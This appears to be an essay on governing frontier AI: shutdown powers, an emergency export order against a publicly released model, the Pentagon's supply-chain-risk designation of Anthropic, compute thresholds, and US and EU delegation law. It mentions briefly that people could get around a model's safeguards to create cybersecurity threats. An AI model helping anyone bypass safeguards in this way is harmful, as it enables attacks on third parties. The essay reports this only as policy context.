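A bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress after the Hugging Face break-in would set a much looser test. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A model can remain capable of causing harm for years without that harm being imminent, so a shutdown based on capability alone would have no natural end and would be closer to a permanent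 ban imposed by an official on one product.

### Ninety minutes in June

In June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department issued an emergency order requiring Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5, a model the company had publicly released days earlier. The department cited reports that people could get around the model's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), the department relied on its powers over exports and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version of Fable.

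The order was fairly narrow on paper because it didn't mention Americans, but a company can hardly check every user's nationality in an hour and a half. That is presumably why Anthropic withdrew the model instead. Anyone applying a test for the least restrictive measure therefore has to consider what the developer can do in the time allowed.

If the safeguards were weak, the department had good reason to act quickly, but outsiders had no published test by which to judge its decision. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, saw the episode as further evidence that AI needs a more stable system of regulation. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had made a similar complaint a few days earlier about a new executive order on AI, which he thought rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

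The government also set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Mondaq points out that the scheme is backed by the threat of export controls. A developer that has seen a rival get 90 minutes' notice may not feel free to refuse.

### Rules for a handful of companies

A rule for frontier developers can't meet Hayek's demand that lawmakers not foresee who will gain or lose, because lawmakers know which few companies the rule will bind and roughly what it will cost each one.

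A weaker kind of impartiality is still possible. Legislators can know exactly whom a rule will affect and still choose it for reasons that would apply to any other company in the same position, as judges do when they decide between the parties in a case. Outsiders can't observe those reasons, but they can check whether the rule uses the hazard to define whom it covers. A rule for "any developer whose model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen" does, and it would cover a new company from its first such model. A rule for "any developer with headquarters in San Francisco and more than 1,000 employees" is just as general in form, but its criteria are unrelated to the risk of an epidemic.

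Real laws fall somewhere between these examples. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. An earlier draft combined a $100 million revenue threshold with a computing-power threshold to spare start-ups, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Using revenue is reasonable because it shows which companies can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company with revenue of $400 million could train an equally dangerous model and avoid those duties. The California Legislature accepted in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

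Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million might have exempted a company because it had good lobbyists, or it might have corrected a figure that was too low. Legislators could make this easier to judge by listing the companies on each side of any threshold they consider and publishing their reasons for choosing it. The list would fit on one page because there are so few developers.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

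A rule that binds only five companies still differs from state action against a single company. Early in 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not let its Claude model be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally found, as the law requires, that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that the matter was urgent, and that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available. The department then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and forbade contractors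 to use them in its work.

The two sides were still negotiating around the same time. On 4 March Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" and asked for one wording change in a clause. In *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, thezvi reproduces the email, which became a court exhibit, and argues that it is extremely hard to reconcile with any explanation other than retaliation.

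Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith is not an adversary. She also found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

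In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, didn't think Congress had meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

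The government had a serious argument. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reports that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in a military mission overseas, and that the Pentagon feared the software might stop working when soldiers depended on it. Any buyer may reject a product that won't do what it needs. The Pentagon's action was also much milder than a shutdown, in that it didn't forbid Anthropic to sell Claude to everyone else. But the Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract without declaring Anthropic a security risk and requiring other businesses to stop using its products in defence work.

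No rule had stated in advance that a supplier's openly stated limits on use would count as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The appeal ruling left Anthropic's designation in force despite the company's win in California. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

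The dispute also weakens confidence in one of California's proposed safeguards, the test for the least restrictive measure. Hegseth had to meet a similar test by finding that no less intrusive measure was available. The court accepted his finding even though his own under secretary had been discussing a milder solution. Judges tend to defer to the military, so they might examine a state official's order more strictly. Still, California's legislators could require officials to list the milder measures they considered and explain why each would fail. They could also define "loss of control" narrowly, since much of the Washington case depended on one broad word, "manipulate".

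### Who changes the number?

Computing-power thresholds go out of date in two directions. If better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year, a threshold that started at T₀ has to fall to

T₀ ÷ gᵗ

after t years to catch models of the same ability. With g at 3, an invented figure, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years.

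Meanwhile, developers use more computing power each year, so more models exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. If the law is meant to apply only to the most advanced models, the threshold should rise. An official told to "keep the threshold up to date" could justify raising or lowering it, and would be deciding whom the law covers. The legislature can prevent this by specifying whether the threshold should follow a level of danger or the leading companies.

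There are several ways to make the change itself.

| Method | Who decides | Likely speed | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The legislature | A year or more | The old number stays |
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Months | The old number stays |
| Annual review (California) | An agency recommends, and the legislature decides | Yearly advice, then as slow as legislation | The old number stays |
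| Expiry date | The legislature, by a fixed deadline | Known in advance | The rule lapses, unless the law names a fallback |

New legislation gives elected members the most control, but they have many other things to do. The EU's AI Act instead instructs the Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, which are legally binding changes to the less essential parts of a law. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a change within three months and extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. The Commission holds that power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

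California considered a similar arrangement in the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The final law instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Only the legislature can make those changes, which keeps the decision with elected members but lets them ignore the advice.

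An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the rule, but it also favors whoever benefits if the rule lapses. A developer that dislikes the threshold would only have to delay the vote, which is usually easier than winning one. The law could instead name a fallback that developers like less, such as automatically halving the threshold, so that they would want a vote too.

The EU's method seems the best of these for a number that needs frequent adjustment, provided the statute states the number's purpose. It suits prohibitions less well, because a decision to forbid something new deserves a vote, and a busy parliament's failure to object is a poor substitute.

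### What American judges allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a federal law that handed too much of it to an agency would be invalid. The test for how much is too much dates from *J. W. Hampton v. United States*, a 1928 case about import duties. Congress had let the president adjust the rates to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and the Supreme Court approved because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. A law requiring an agency to adjust a computing threshold so that it follows a stated level of danger would be much the same kind of law.

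The test is easy to pass. The Court has used it to strike down laws only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as vague as one to regulate broadcasters in the "public interest". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it declined, by six votes to three, to tighten the test. The case concerned a fund that telephone companies pay into, which subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress hadn't capped the payments, but it had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect what was "sufficient" for purposes the law described. The majority held that this set both a minimum and a maximum.

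American judges would therefore probably accept a statute that required an agency to keep the risk of catastrophe "acceptably low", and might even accept one that required it to make AI "beneficial". The doctrine does not require Congress to choose a risk threshold, so members who think elected officials should choose it will have to write it into the law themselves.

The case also matters for private verifiers. The challengers argued that Congress couldn't let a private company calculate how much money the telephone fund needs. The Court disagreed because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decision. A federal law could use licensed verifiers in the same way, if an official made the binding decision. State laws have to satisfy state constitutions instead. California's courts ask whether the legislature itself settled the fundamental policy and provided safeguards against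 misuse, which is closer to what Hayek demanded.

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The case concerned herring boats that had to carry government-approved observers. The law was unclear about whether the boats' owners had to pay for the observers, who cost up to $710 a day. A law that put evaluators inside AI companies without specifying who pays for them would invite the same kind of lawsuit.

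Judges still give much weight to an agency's findings of fact, especially scientific ones. An agency's finding that a model doubled novices' success rate would probably survive a challenge. But judges would not defer in the same way to its view that "frontier model" includes a small model copied from a larger one. Congress can still give an agency power to define a term, but it must do so clearly, and judges will check that the agency stays within the limits. This puts more pressure on legislators to write definitions carefully, and may slow an agency that needs to apply old words to new systems.

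### Experts whom the president can fire

A third ruling affects whether the experts can give unwelcome answers. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the dismissal letters said only that keeping them was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and ruled the statute's limits unconstitutional, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains.

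Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own", and so must answer to him. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Court had given the president a power "unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). Roberts's view has some merit for AI, because voters can punish a president for a disastrous release but can't vote out a commissioner.

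However, an agency that can block a model exercises executive power. Congress could no longer protect its head from dismissal by a president who wanted a friendly company's model approved quickly or a critic's model stopped. People who want an independent AI regulator often have central banks in mind, but a new AI agency couldn't count on the same treatment as the Federal Reserve, which the Supreme Court called "uniquely structured" in a 2025 order.

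The Court left room for protecting a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". Congress might therefore have a scientific body with no power to stop anything test models and publish its results by a fixed date, and leave the decision to an official who answers to the president. The president could still get the decision he wanted, but he would have to overrule a published finding. The ruling doesn't apply to state agencies, so California may be able to protect its own experts better than the federal government can.

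### Delegation in the European Union

The EU's courts are stricter about what legislators and the Commission can delegate. The rule comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), in which an Italian steel company objected to charges for a scheme that kept scrap metal affordable. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left private bodies to run the scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use could be checked against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion, because then a body without that responsibility under the treaties would be making choices in its place.

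The AI Act's scientific panel fits this rule well, because it only advises the Commission. The private committees that write technical standards are a harder case. The Commission checks their work before giving it legal force, but this check is of little use if the Commission lacks the staff to examine the standards properly.

In 2014 the Court relaxed the rule a little in a case about emergency powers. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the agency could act only if markets or financial stability were under threat and national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately. The agency's bans also expire after three months unless it renews them. A legislature could put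 a similar time limit on emergency powers over AI, though a developer whose main product is switched off would want the ban to expire within days.
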